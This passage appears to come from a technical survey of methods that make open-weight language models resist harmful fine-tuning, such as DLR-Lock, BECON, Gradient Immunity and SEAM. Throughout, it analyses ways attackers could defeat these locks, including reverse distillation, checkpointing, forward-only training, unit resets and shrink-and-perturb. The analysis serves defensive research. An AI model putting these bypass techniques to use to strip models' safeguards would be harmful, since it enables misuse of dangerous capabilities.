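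The difference is mainly in memory. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing all the gradients takes fewer than 6 times as many operations as running the function, and typically 2 to 3 times as many, but the storage needed can grow in proportion to the number of operations. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the limit on operations as a general theorem. It also notes that checkpointing, which stores only some of the signals and recomputes the rest, reduces memory use but adds computation. So a developer cannot design a model that takes little arithmetic to run but a thousand times as much to differentiate. A lock of this kind has to exploit either memory or the fact that computers perform some operations much less efficiently than others.

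### How DLR-Lock works

A language model is a stack of blocks. Each contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. DLR-Lock leaves attention alone and replaces every MLP with a deep low-rank residual network. If $h_i$ is the list of $d$ numbers that represents a token at layer $i$, the next layer computes

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha_i\,U_i\,\sigma\big(V_i\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)\big)$$

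RMSNorm is a normalization layer. The matrix $V_i$ compresses RMSNorm's output to a much shorter list of length $r$, $\sigma$ is an activation function, and $U_i$ expands the list back to its original length. The full layer adds the result to its input as a small correction, scaled by a learned number $\alpha_i$.

Each thin layer has about $2dr$ weights, so a developer can fit many of them into the space of one MLP. In Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters, each of the 28 MLPs has about 9.4 million weights. With $d = 1{,}024$ and $r = 32$, a thin layer has about 66,000, so 141 of them fit. A signal then passes through almost 4,000 thin layers in the model.

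Running the locked model takes about the same arithmetic as before, but for each token, training has to store roughly

$$(3d+2r)\times 141 \approx 442{,}000$$

numbers per block. For the batches of 8,192 tokens used in the main experiments, that comes to about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number, far more than the 80 gigabytes on the graphics processor (GPU) the researchers used.

The developer fits the new networks in two phases. In the first, module-wise regression, each deep network learns independently to copy the output of the MLP it will replace. Small errors remain and add up over 28 blocks, so the second phase, logit distillation, trains all the deep networks together until the whole model predicts nearly the same next-token probabilities as the original. Both phases aim only to match the original. The shape of the network makes training harder, so the developer never has to search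 for weights that resist it.

### Quality and speed

The table shows how Qwen3-0.6B performed before locking and after each phase. Lower perplexity is better, and the other rows give percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Original | After regression | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, web text used for locking | 14.9 | 21.8 | 14.9 |
| Perplexity, WikiText-103 | 21.5 | 182 | 23.4 |
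| MMLU | 40.3 | 31.1 | 36.8 |
| ARC Easy | 55.9 | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 33.7 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| HellaSwag | 47.3 | 40.5 | 43.5 |
| WinoGrande | 56.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 |
| BoolQ | 63.8 | 62.6 | 63.8 |
| PIQA | 67.3 | 63.4 | 65.3 |

The locked model writes and predicts text almost as well as before but has lost some knowledge. The loss was greater in Qwen3-8B. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 73.0 to 58.1, a drop few developers would accept.

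Sakamoto and colleagues give two reasons for it. They didn't have the data Alibaba had trained the model on, and they gave the 8-billion-parameter model no more distillation data than the small one. Tripling the second phase brought the small model's WikiText perplexity back to 21.5. They also pretrained three models themselves and locked them using the same data. Their benchmark scores fell by at most 2.9 points, but these models were so weak that their MMLU scores were close to guessing even before locking. It is therefore still uncertain whether DLR-Lock can preserve a strong model's knowledge.

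Locked models are also slower to run, because a GPU handles a few large matrix multiplications faster than a long chain of small ones. With custom code, the locked Qwen3-8B took 5.9 times as long as the original to read a prompt of 128 tokens, 2.0 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.2 times as long for 32,768. The difference shrinks with longer prompts because more of the time goes to attention, which the lock doesn't change. The slowdown is probably worse when a model generates text, which it does one token at a time. A developer can make the model faster by using fewer, wider layers, but the lock then hinders training less.

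### Fine-tuning a locked model

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned the original and locked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for 5,000 steps. They tried four learning rates between 0.000003 and 0.0001. At the lower rates the locked model learned more slowly and leveled off at a higher loss. At the highest rate its training diverged, while the original trained normally. The locked model's best loss was 2.50, compared with 2.34 for the original. Keeping the learning rate constant instead of lowering it over time did not close the gap.

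To compare costs at equal quality, Sakamoto and colleagues asked how soon the original reached the locked model's best loss. It needed 4.8 times fewer tokens. The locked model also had to recompute its stored signals, which adds a third to the arithmetic for each token. The difference in computation is therefore

$$4.8 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = 6.4$$

They treat this as a floor for ordinary fine-tuning, because it assumes that the hardware performs every operation equally fast.

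The difference in elapsed time was 109-fold. The researchers say this overstates the burden, because it includes the slow forward pass of unoptimized code. Each training step took 5.3 seconds, compared with 0.22 for the original, a ratio of 24. Standard compilation, which combines many small operations, reduced the ratio to 5.3. If compilation doesn't affect how many tokens are needed, training would take about 25 times as long for an attacker who used it. The ratio might fall further, because the researchers wrote custom code only for the forward pass and someone else could write it for the backward pass.

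The results for other tasks vary a good deal. The table shows how many times more training the locked version of the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model needed. The "tokens" column compares how many tokens each version needed to reach the same loss, or 90 percent accuracy for movie reviews. The "time" column compares how long each version took to reach those same targets, except for general instructions and harmful requests, where the target is each version's own lowest loss.

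| Task | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 2.4 | 40 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Harmful requests (BeaverTails) | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.6 | 28 |
| Computer code | 1.6 | 26.6 |
| Judging movie reviews (SST-2) | 0.9 | 14.7 |

The locked model learned to judge movie reviews in slightly fewer steps than the original. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already has features that separate praise from criticism, so fine-tuning hardly needs to change the MLPs. The same may be true of removing refusals, which usually takes only a small change to what the model has already learned. This is an inference, but if it is right, the lock may slow the most common attack only by making each step take longer.

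The result for harmful requests is inconclusive because it measures how well the model predicts harmful answers written by others. The researchers did not check whether the fine-tuned model would produce harmful answers itself.

### Ways around the lock

Checkpointing removes most of the memory problem. With checkpointing, the locked model in the researchers' main test needed 31.8 gigabytes, less than the 37.6 gigabytes the original model used without it. The researchers prove that memory use rises in proportion to $d/r$, which is 32 for this model, but their proof assumes an attacker who stores every signal.

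Freezing the deep networks and training only the rest of the model helps an attacker less than one might expect. Gradients for earlier blocks still have to pass back through every thin layer, which requires storing the input to each RMSNorm. These inputs alone take up about 70 gigabytes in the main test. An attacker could block the gradients at the deep networks, but the earlier blocks would then receive misleading gradients.

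Applying LoRA to the attention layers made each step faster than in full fine-tuning of the locked model, but still much slower than in fine-tuning the original model. LoRA's best loss was 2.64, worse than the 2.50 from full fine-tuning.

An attacker can also train without a backward pass. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, showed that a program can estimate the gradient by nudging the weights in random directions and measuring how the loss changes, using no more memory than inference. In Li and Ding's *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2026), such a step on a 14-billion-parameter model took only 1.16 percent longer than the inference it required. Sakamoto and colleagues did not test this approach. It generally needs many more steps than ordinary training, so it may not take less compute overall, but it avoids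 the difference between inference and training that DLR-Lock relies on.

The most serious threat is reverse distillation, in which the attacker trains ordinary MLPs to imitate the deep networks. The lock hardly hinders this attack, because the attacker only has to run the locked model, not train it. In the researchers' tests, the least compute that brought a recovery close to the best result was $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, slightly more than locking the model had taken and about 50 times as much as one 5,000-step fine-tuning run. At 200 trillion operations per second, one GPU would need about ten hours, not counting the time to run the locked model.

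The measured compute is a lower bound on what full recovery requires, since the recovered models were still improving when training stopped. Recovery was also less efficient with other web text than with the text used for locking, which an outsider may not have. Ordinary MLPs may no longer be able to copy each deep network exactly after the second phase of locking, because the networks adjust to one another in that phase. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that recovery takes about a fifth of the compute of an efficient pretraining run for a model of this size. Developers usually pretrain small models for much longer than that efficient run, so recovery would take a much smaller share of typical pretraining compute.

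Someone who wants to fine-tune a model once has no reason to pay 50 times the price of a fine-tuning run to recover it, but one person can recover the model and share it with everyone else. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face from which someone had removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, many uploaded by other people. These copies remain available even if the original is taken down. If 1,000 people used one recovered model, the cost per person would be a twentieth of the cost of a fine-tuning run. A recovered model would also run faster than the locked one, so even people who never fine-tune models would have a reason to prefer it.

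### Loss of plasticity or a higher price?

The locked Qwen3-0.6B lost some plasticity, since it needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original and never reached the original's best loss. The rest of the 109-fold delay comes from slower steps, which make training more expensive but don't reduce how much the model learns from each step.

The depth of the new networks seems to affect only how long training takes. The researchers made eight locked versions of their own 1.7-billion-parameter model, replacing each MLP with between 1 and 142 layers, and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text. The deeper versions took longer to train, but all eight learned about equally well from the same number of tokens. They also leveled off at about the same loss, which was higher than the original model's.

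Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the shared loss of plasticity to the mismatch between the new networks and the MLPs they replaced. Distillation itself may also leave weights that are a worse starting point for learning. Replacing each MLP with a distilled copy of the same shape would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The developer's own work also shows that a locked model can still learn. In the second phase of locking, gradient descent through the full stack of thin layers reduced perplexity on WikiText-103 from 182 to 23.4. The lock mostly slows such training, which matters little if an attack is short. Even if the lock lengthened a 30-step attack to 144 steps, as the ratio for Wikipedia text would suggest, the attack would take about 13 minutes on one GPU at the unoptimized speed.

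## Blocking harmful learning while leaving other learning possible

SpecDef and DLR-Lock hinder all fine-tuning, so a clinic adapting a model to its own records faces the same obstacle as someone training it to help make a nerve agent. Other methods try to hinder only harmful training, either by slowing it down or by making it damage the model's general abilities. In their designers' own tests, two of these methods left models able to learn simple harmless tasks about as well as before. But harmful and harmless tasks rely on many of the same features a model learns in pretraining, which probably limits how selective such methods can be.

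### The cost of locking everything

People fine-tune open-weight models for many legitimate reasons, and a safeguard that blocked all learning would prevent these uses too. For example, a company could not correct a mistake that the model keeps making, and a school could not train the model to refuse requests unsuitable for children.

The developer would lose much less, because it still has the unlocked original. It can fix a bug or improve the refusals in that model, then release a new locked version. Everyone else would have to wait for that version because they could not repair the one they have.

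The main argument for accepting this drawback is that attackers cannot get around a general lock by choosing different data. A developer building a selective lock needs examples of what to block, and an attacker may use something else. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* warns that its protection may weaken if the harmful behavior differs substantially from the examples used to build it.

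A general lock would also block harmless training that happens to weaken refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a model that lost only about 10 percent of its accuracy on science questions after harmless fine-tuning, while its refusals declined much more sharply. A lock that allowed all harmless training would not prevent this decline in refusals.

A general lock would remove much of the reason for releasing the weights. People could still run the model privately and study how it works, but those who need to adapt it would choose a different model or look for an unlocked copy. A selective lock would give them less reason to do so.

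### Making only the harmful task badly conditioned

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, define precisely what a selective lock should do, for a very simple kind of attack. The attacker leaves the model's features as they are and trains only a new final layer on top of them. The features come from multiplying the input by a matrix $\theta$. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the inputs in a dataset and the loss is the squared error, then the Hessian for the new layer is, up to a constant factor,

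$$H(\theta)=\theta^\top K\theta, \qquad K=X^\top X$$

The matrix $K$ describes how large each input feature is in the data and how the features vary together. The condition number $\kappa$ of the Hessian is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and a high value can make gradient descent slow.

Let $K_H$ stand for the harmful data and $K_P$ for the pretraining data. A model counts as immunized if

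$$\kappa(\theta^\top K_H\theta)\gg\kappa(K_H) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa(\theta^\top K_P\theta)\le\kappa(K_P)$$

and if it still performs about as well on the pretraining task. In other words, the model's features must make the harmful task much harder to learn than it would be from the raw inputs, without making the other task any harder.

Suppose there are two input features. The first is large in the pretraining data and the second is large in the harmful data:

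$$K_P=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have a condition number of 100. If the developer makes the first feature ten times smaller, the condition number falls to 1 for the pretraining task and rises to 10,000 for the harmful one. With the learning rate set to one divided by the highest curvature, the pretraining task then takes one step, while the slowest part of the harmful error takes about 46,000 steps to shrink by 99 percent, up from about 460 before the change.

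Real data are not so tidy, so Zheng and colleagues find $\theta$ by training. Leaving out the numbers that set the weight of each term, they minimize

$$R_{\text{ill}}\big(\theta^\top K_H\theta\big)+R_{\text{well}}\big(\theta^\top K_P\theta\big)+L_P(\omega,\theta)$$

where $L_P$ is the ordinary loss on the pretraining task and $\omega$ is the final layer for that task. For a matrix with smaller dimension $p$ and $k$ nonzero singular values $\sigma_i$, the two penalties are

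$$R_{\text{well}}=\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{2}-\frac{1}{2p}\sum_i\sigma_i^2, \qquad R_{\text{ill}}=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{2k}\sum_i\sigma_i^2-\frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{2}}$$

The first penalty is zero when all the singular values are equal. The second shrinks as the average squared singular value rises further above the smallest. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, small enough gradient steps on these penalties always move the condition numbers in the intended directions.

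The method works only if the two datasets differ in certain ways. If $K_H$ is a multiple of $K_P$, the two Hessians are also multiples of each other, so they have the same condition number whatever the developer does. More generally, Zheng and colleagues say that if the two matrices have the same singular vectors when ordered by singular value, no $\theta$ can both maximize the condition number for the harmful data and minimize the other.

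Someone with the weights can also do things this analysis does not consider. In the example, they could undo the lock by multiplying the first feature by 10 before training the new layer. They could also train the rest of the network. Zheng and colleagues report that their method still works in deeper image-recognition networks, which the theory does not cover, but they did not apply it to large language models.

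*Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, a July 2026 paper by Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, also ties curvature to particular data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say it studies changes that alter curvature but not a model's outputs, with guarantees that depend on specified assumptions about the attack. The guarantees would not cover an attacker whose training broke those assumptions.

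### Why flatness matters too

A high condition number does not guarantee slow learning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out that the usual formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, and the actual error can fall much faster. In the two-feature example, an attacker whose error lay entirely along the second feature would need one step, even with a condition number of 10,000.

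The paper also derives lower limits, which show that progress is slow if the condition number is high and the gradients stay small throughout training. Its method, BECON, therefore looks for weights on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but nearly flat.

In an example from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, a plateau stops learning entirely. A model multiplies its input by the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, and an attacker wants that product to be 1. If $a=0$ and $b=1$, the output is always zero, but one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 1 solves the task. If both weights are zero, the output is still always zero, but the gradient is zero too, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

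However, plateaus can be easy to leave. If the attacker first changes both weights to 0.01, gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.5 raises their product above 0.9 in 13 steps.

To find a plateau in a language model, BECON takes a trial step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss $L_H$ fastest:

$$\theta_{\text{pert}}=\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_H(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert}$$

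For a small step, the improvement is approximately

$$L_H(\theta)-L_H(\theta_{\text{pert}})\approx\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert$$

BECON trains the model to make this improvement small, which shrinks the gradient. It gives extra weight to the harmful examples whose loss changes most.

Computing the condition number of a language model's Hessian would take far too much work, so BECON uses a substitute. It splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups, computes the gradient $g_k$ for each group, and treats the squared lengths of these gradients as rough measures of curvature. The complete objective is

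$$L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2-\lambda_3\max_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests, $L_{\text{plateau}}$ is the weighted improvement from the trial step, and the $\lambda$ values set the balance.

The last term rewards a large gradient for one group, which seems to conflict with the plateau. Both are possible if the groups' gradients point in different directions and mostly cancel. But an attacker who trained only on examples like those in the steepest group might find no plateau.

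The researchers tested the two parts separately on Llama-2-7B. After safety training, they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, 20 percent of them harmful and the rest math problems. With ordinary safety training, the model then gave harmful answers to 23.9 percent of malicious prompts. Adding only the condition-number terms reduced this to 20.1 percent, adding only the plateau term reduced it to 10.4 percent, and adding both reduced it to 3.7 percent. In this test, flatness alone helped more than bad conditioning alone. The test represents a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and controls the training settings. An attacker who has the weights can train more aggressively, which weakens the protection.

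### Stopping gradients from harmful examples

*Gradient Immunity* takes a more direct approach. Its method inserts a gate after the model's last block that is supposed to let gradients from harmless examples through and stop those from harmful ones. The first part of the gate, the cubic layer, receives a list of numbers $h$ that represents a token and outputs

$$O(h)=(hWh^\top)\,h$$

The developer runs a set of harmful examples through the model, finds directions in which their representations $h$ have almost no component, and builds $W$ from those directions, so $hW$ is close to zero for these examples. Each term in the cubic layer's gradient contains $hW$ or its equivalent, so the gradient is also close to zero. A second layer, the inverse adapter, then restores $h$ to its original size so the model's answers don't change.

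*Gradient Immunity* attributes the blocking to the cubic layer. But the two layers together give back exactly what they received, so by the chain rule they also pass gradients back unchanged, except where $hWh^\top$ is exactly zero. In practice, the blocking comes from an explicit rule that sets the gradient to zero whenever

$$\frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}\le\tau$$

The developer chooses the threshold $\tau$ so that the rule blocks every harmful example in a reference set. The method works only if the attacker's training software follows this rule, so it assumes that nobody can remove the gate.

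Fine-tuning an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench from 1 to 74 percent. With the gate, the rate stayed at 1 percent. This result was almost inevitable because the attacker used the same 100 examples that the developer had used to build the gate, so the layers being trained received no gradient.

The paper acknowledges that harmful examples unlike those in the reference set can get past the gate. They may then gradually change the representations the gate relies on, so that it stops blocking other examples too. Adding many more examples to the reference set isn't a simple remedy, because there may be no direction left that all of them avoid.

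### Making harmful training damage the model

Two older methods, TAR and RepNoise, are also meant to make harmful training less productive. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes TAR as a form of meta-learning that simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less. RepNoise trains the model until its internal representations of harmful text resemble random noise, which gives an attacker fewer useful features to build on.

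Wang and colleagues argue that such defenses make an attack more expensive but leave the harmful gradient a good guide for the attacker. Their own method, SEAM, is meant to make following that gradient ruin the model. It develops the idea of self-destructing models from the 2023 work by Henderson and colleagues. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine of the angle between them as negative as possible:

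$$L_{\text{sd}}=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

A small step of harmful training at learning rate $\eta$ changes the harmless loss by about

$$-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

If the gradients point in opposite directions, this change is positive, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it gets better at the harmful one.

A short attack might not damage the model enough, so SEAM also raises the model's loss on harmful answers before release, which forces the attacker to train for longer, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues added this defense to Llama-2-7B in 500 training steps, using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples. They avoided computing the Hessian by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

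The trap has a weakness because some direction lowers both losses at once unless the two gradients are exactly opposite. For example, if the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, one step can lower each loss half as fast as the best step of the same length for that loss alone. An attacker might therefore avoid much of the damage by mixing harmless examples into the training data.

Two related methods aim for collapse in other ways. According to Wang and colleagues, CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to produce a fixed token after that step, while SDD is meant to make high-quality answers less likely after harmful fine-tuning. A collapsed model is useless to the attacker, but as with SpecDef, the attacker still has the original file and can try again with other settings.

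### Are these methods loss of plasticity?

Condition-number immunization, BECON, TAR and RepNoise aim to make a model worse at learning selected tasks, so if they work, they cause a selective loss of plasticity. BECON's plateau resembles the state of dormant units, which receive almost no gradient, but BECON is meant to make the gradient vanish only for harmful data. The papers don't describe these methods as causing a loss of plasticity or compare the plateau to dormant units.

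Harmful training still readily changes self-destructing models, but it makes them lose the skills they already had. This is closer to deliberately induced forgetting than to loss of plasticity. SEAM does some of both, because it also lengthens the attacker's path to the harmful behavior.

A model can need more training steps without learning more slowly, because it may start from a higher loss. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues describe a model with a single weight whose loss shrinks by the same factor at every step, wherever training starts. If each step reduces the loss by 19 percent, lowering it to 0.005 takes 22 steps from 0.5 but only 11 from 0.05. A model that has unlearned a harmful skill may therefore take longer than the original model to reach the same loss on that skill, even if it has lost no plasticity.

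Curvature does not seem to explain the older methods the way it explains SpecDef. In their SpecDef paper, Rosati and colleagues write that simply flattening the loss is unlikely to protect a model, since an attacker can use a higher learning rate. But after analyzing earlier defenses, they suggest that a subtler reduction in curvature, based on how singular vectors align, might provide some resistance. This is compatible with BECON's results, in which small harmful gradients mattered more than a high condition number. Rosati and colleagues also say that flattening curvature is even easier to defeat than raising it, and their analysis of the earlier defenses includes an attack that defeats them.

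### Whether harmful and harmless tasks use different features

A selective method works only if harmful and harmless tasks differ in a way it can exploit. If both depend on the same features, blocking one will hinder the other. Tests on harmless tasks are somewhat encouraging. The table shows Llama-2-7B's percentage scores before and after the researchers applied BECON or SEAM. The starting scores differ slightly because the two research groups tested the original model separately.

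| Test | Original | With BECON | Original | With SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.7 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.9 | 42.5 | 30.1 | 30.7 |
| ARC Easy | 76.3 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 71.5 |
| HellaSwag | 59.0 | 55.3 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| Movie reviews, after fine-tuning | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| News topics, after fine-tuning | 84.1 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| Math problems, after fine-tuning | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 17.3 |

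With both methods, the model could still learn to sort reviews and news articles. But a pretrained model may already have most of the features it needs for such tasks, as Sakamoto and colleagues suggested about movie reviews, so these results are weak evidence that it can still learn something new. Both methods lowered scores on math problems, which are a more demanding test. BECON also lowered the model's scores on ARC Easy and HellaSwag by several points before any fine-tuning.

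None of these tasks closely resembles the harmful training the methods are meant to block. Training a model on drug interactions, as a pharmacist might want to do, is a harder case because that knowledge overlaps with knowledge about poisons.

*Gradient Immunity* set the gate's threshold strictly enough to block every harmful example in the reference set. The gate still let through all the harmless examples in two of the three datasets. In the third, BeaverTails, where harmless and harmful examples are harder to tell apart, it blocked 21 percent of the harmless ones with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 31 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. A legitimate user with similar data would lose about the same share of their training examples. A looser threshold would block fewer harmless examples but let more harmful ones through.

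Harmless pretraining can also prepare a model for a task it has never seen. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested this with a very small pretrained language model and a harmless classification task. The model did no better than chance before training on the task, but learned it in about 75 steps. A network with random weights also started at chance and had not learned the task after 1,000 steps. The pretrained model evidently had features that helped it learn, although they did not show in its initial score.

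Something similar may be true of dangerous knowledge. In the experiments on hazardous biology described earlier, a model pretrained without texts on the subject needed only a fifth more updates than a model pretrained on everything to reach the same score on the training questions. A developer could try to remove the features that helped it learn so quickly, but the model probably needs many of them for ordinary biology.

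Refusals may be easier to isolate than knowledge. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that the curvature associated with safety is concentrated in relatively few directions, more so than for the other task it examined. In principle, a developer could protect those directions and leave the rest of the model free to learn. However, harmless fine-tuning increased the curvature of the loss on the safety task in the model's late layers, where refusals became fragile. Protecting refusals there might therefore require restricting some of the changes that harmless training makes.

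## Restoring plasticity with methods from continual learning

Researchers in continual learning have developed many ways to keep networks trainable, and anyone who downloads a locked model can try them on it. Some methods reset units that contribute nothing or add new weights, which leaves the model's knowledge intact. Others shrink or randomize weights the model is using, so an attacker would have to reteach the model part of what it knew. A lock is therefore more useful if an attacker can undo it only by damaging weights the model needs.

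None of the studies behind these methods reports testing them on a deliberately locked network. Most apply their method from the start of training to prevent plasticity loss, whereas an attacker starts with a finished model that has already lost plasticity. Much of what follows about locks is therefore inference.

### Resetting units that contribute little

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces ReDo, a method that resets dormant units at regular intervals during training. If a unit's average activation, relative to the average for its layer, is at or below a threshold, the unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero:

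$$w_i^{\text{in}} \sim p_{\text{init}}, \qquad w_i^{\text{out}} = 0$$

Here $p_{\text{init}}$ is the distribution of the network's initial weights. With a threshold of zero, ReDo resets only units that output zero for every input in the sample, so the network's outputs for those inputs stay the same.

Suppose a network consists of a single ReLU unit with an incoming weight of −2 and an outgoing weight of 1. Given an input of 1, it should output 1. The unit is inactive, so the output is 0 and neither weight receives a gradient. ReDo might change the incoming weight to 0.5 and the outgoing weight to 0. The output is still 0, but the outgoing weight now has a gradient of −0.5. One training step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises it to 0.05, after which both weights receive gradients.

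The researchers tested ReDo on agents learning to play 17 Atari video games. These agents did better than agents trained with weight decay and agents that had one whole layer reset periodically. In two further experiments, removing every dormant unit during training did not affect the agents' performance, but resetting random units or the most active ones made it collapse.

Continual backpropagation, developed by Dohare and colleagues, replaces a small fraction of the units in each layer at every training step. It picks the units with the lowest running average of

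$$\frac{|h_i-\hat f_i|\,\sum_k |w_{ik}^{\text{out}}|}{\sum_j |w_{ji}^{\text{in}}|}$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $\hat f_i$ is its recent average output. The top of the fraction is large if the unit's output varies and strongly affects the next layer. The bottom lowers the rating of units with large incoming weights, which tend to adapt slowly. As in ReDo, a replaced unit gets fresh incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The method also adds the old unit's average contribution to the next layer's biases, which softens the effect of losing it.

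In the scrambled-digit experiment, continual backpropagation was the only method tested that kept accuracy from falling over 800 tasks. Networks trained with it had almost no dead units, and their weights stayed small. On the pairs of ImageNet classes, networks trained this way were more accurate on the 5,000th task than on the first.

The method may be riskier in a finished model, because it replaces a fixed share of units whether or not any are useless. In a layer of 2,000 units, a replacement rate of 0.0001 replaces one unit every five examples. After 10,000 examples, it has made 2,000 replacements, enough for the whole layer, although it may often pick the same units again. A pretrained model could lose rare facts this way.

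These results suggest that a lock made of dormant units would be weak. An attacker could run the model on a sample of text, find the silent units and reset them without losing anything the model does on that text. The main risk is erasing a unit that is silent on ordinary text but responds to chemistry, for example, so the attacker could include chemistry texts in the sample.

A developer could also try to make ReDo reset the wrong units. Suppose a layer has 99 working units with an average activation of 1, and the developer adds a unit that always outputs 1,000 but has outgoing weights of zero. The layer's average rises to about 11, so the working units now score about 0.09. ReDo's usual threshold is 0.1, so it would reset all 99. But the attacker would soon notice the damage, go back to the original file and try another measure. Continual backpropagation, for example, would give the constant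 unit a rating of zero and replace it first.

Coetzer and Schreuder (2026), in *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning*, studied a situation closer to an attacker's. They reset selected weights in pretrained image-recognition networks to new random values, then fine-tuned the networks on other images. Both convolutional networks and vision transformers learned faster and became more accurate than without the resets, with negligible extra computation. The loss of plasticity they repaired was a side effect of ordinary pretraining, so one induced deliberately might respond differently.

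Resets can also help language models during fine-tuning. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) found that repeated training on the same data steadily increased the number of dormant units in two models with 3 billion parameters. Periodic resets reactivated dormant units and limited how far the weights drifted.

### Shrinking and perturbing the weights

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, developed a repair for networks that have already been trained. They trained an 18-layer network on half of an image dataset and then on all of it, and trained a fresh network on the full dataset from the start. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the first network classified 51.7 percent of new images correctly and the fresh one 56.2 percent. With Adam, the figures were 74.4 and 78.0 percent.

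Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before training continues:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

This closed the gap, and the network still fitted the data much faster than a fresh one. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) describes a version in which the noise is a scaled-down set of fresh starting weights, $\gamma\theta_{\text{init}}$.

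Moderate shrinking does little harm to accuracy. In a ReLU network with $K$ layers and no biases or normalization, multiplying the weights by $\lambda$ multiplies every output by $\lambda^K$, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. With three layers and a $\lambda$ of 0.8, the outputs shrink to about half their size. If the network had given two answers scores of 4 and 0, its confidence in the first would fall from 98 to 89 percent. In tests by Ash and Adams, a small network with biases lost accuracy only when $\lambda$ was below 0.6. The 18-layer network kept its accuracy under even more shrinking, because its normalization layers compensated for much of it.

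The noise is a bigger problem for the attacker, because noise strong enough to restore plasticity might also erase knowledge the attacker wants. Springer and colleagues found that noise damages a language model more the longer the model has trained.

Stronger shrinking also lengthens the training that follows. Ash and Adams found a similar tradeoff when they tried to close the gap by changing the learning rate and batch size instead. Some settings made the previously trained network as accurate as a fresh one, but training then took about as long as starting over. The final weights had little in common with those from the first round, which suggests that the network had forgotten what it learned there. An attacker who restored plasticity this way would gain little from having the pretrained model.

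### Penalties on the weights

Weight decay acts too slowly to repair a finished model during a short attack. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, halving a weight by decay alone takes about 690,000 steps. An attacker who wanted smaller weights would do better to shrink them in a single step.

Weight decay during fine-tuning also does not seem to make up for too little weight decay in pretraining. Han and colleagues varied the weight decay, learning rate and batch size of fine-tuning, and models pretrained with stronger weight decay still had an advantage.

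In the scrambled-digit experiment, Dohare and colleagues found that weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced plasticity loss but increased the share of dead units and made the features more redundant. Shrink and perturb, which also adds noise to the weights, left fewer dead units and almost eliminated the decline in accuracy. But both methods worked only within a narrow range of settings and made plasticity loss worse outside it.

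Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, proposed pulling the weights toward their starting values $\theta_0$ instead of toward zero. Their method, L2 Init, adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ to the ordinary training loss:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

L2 Init was among the three best of eight methods on each of five sequences of image tasks. In one sequence, a network memorized random labels for 1,200 digit images and then did the same with new labels, 50 times in all.

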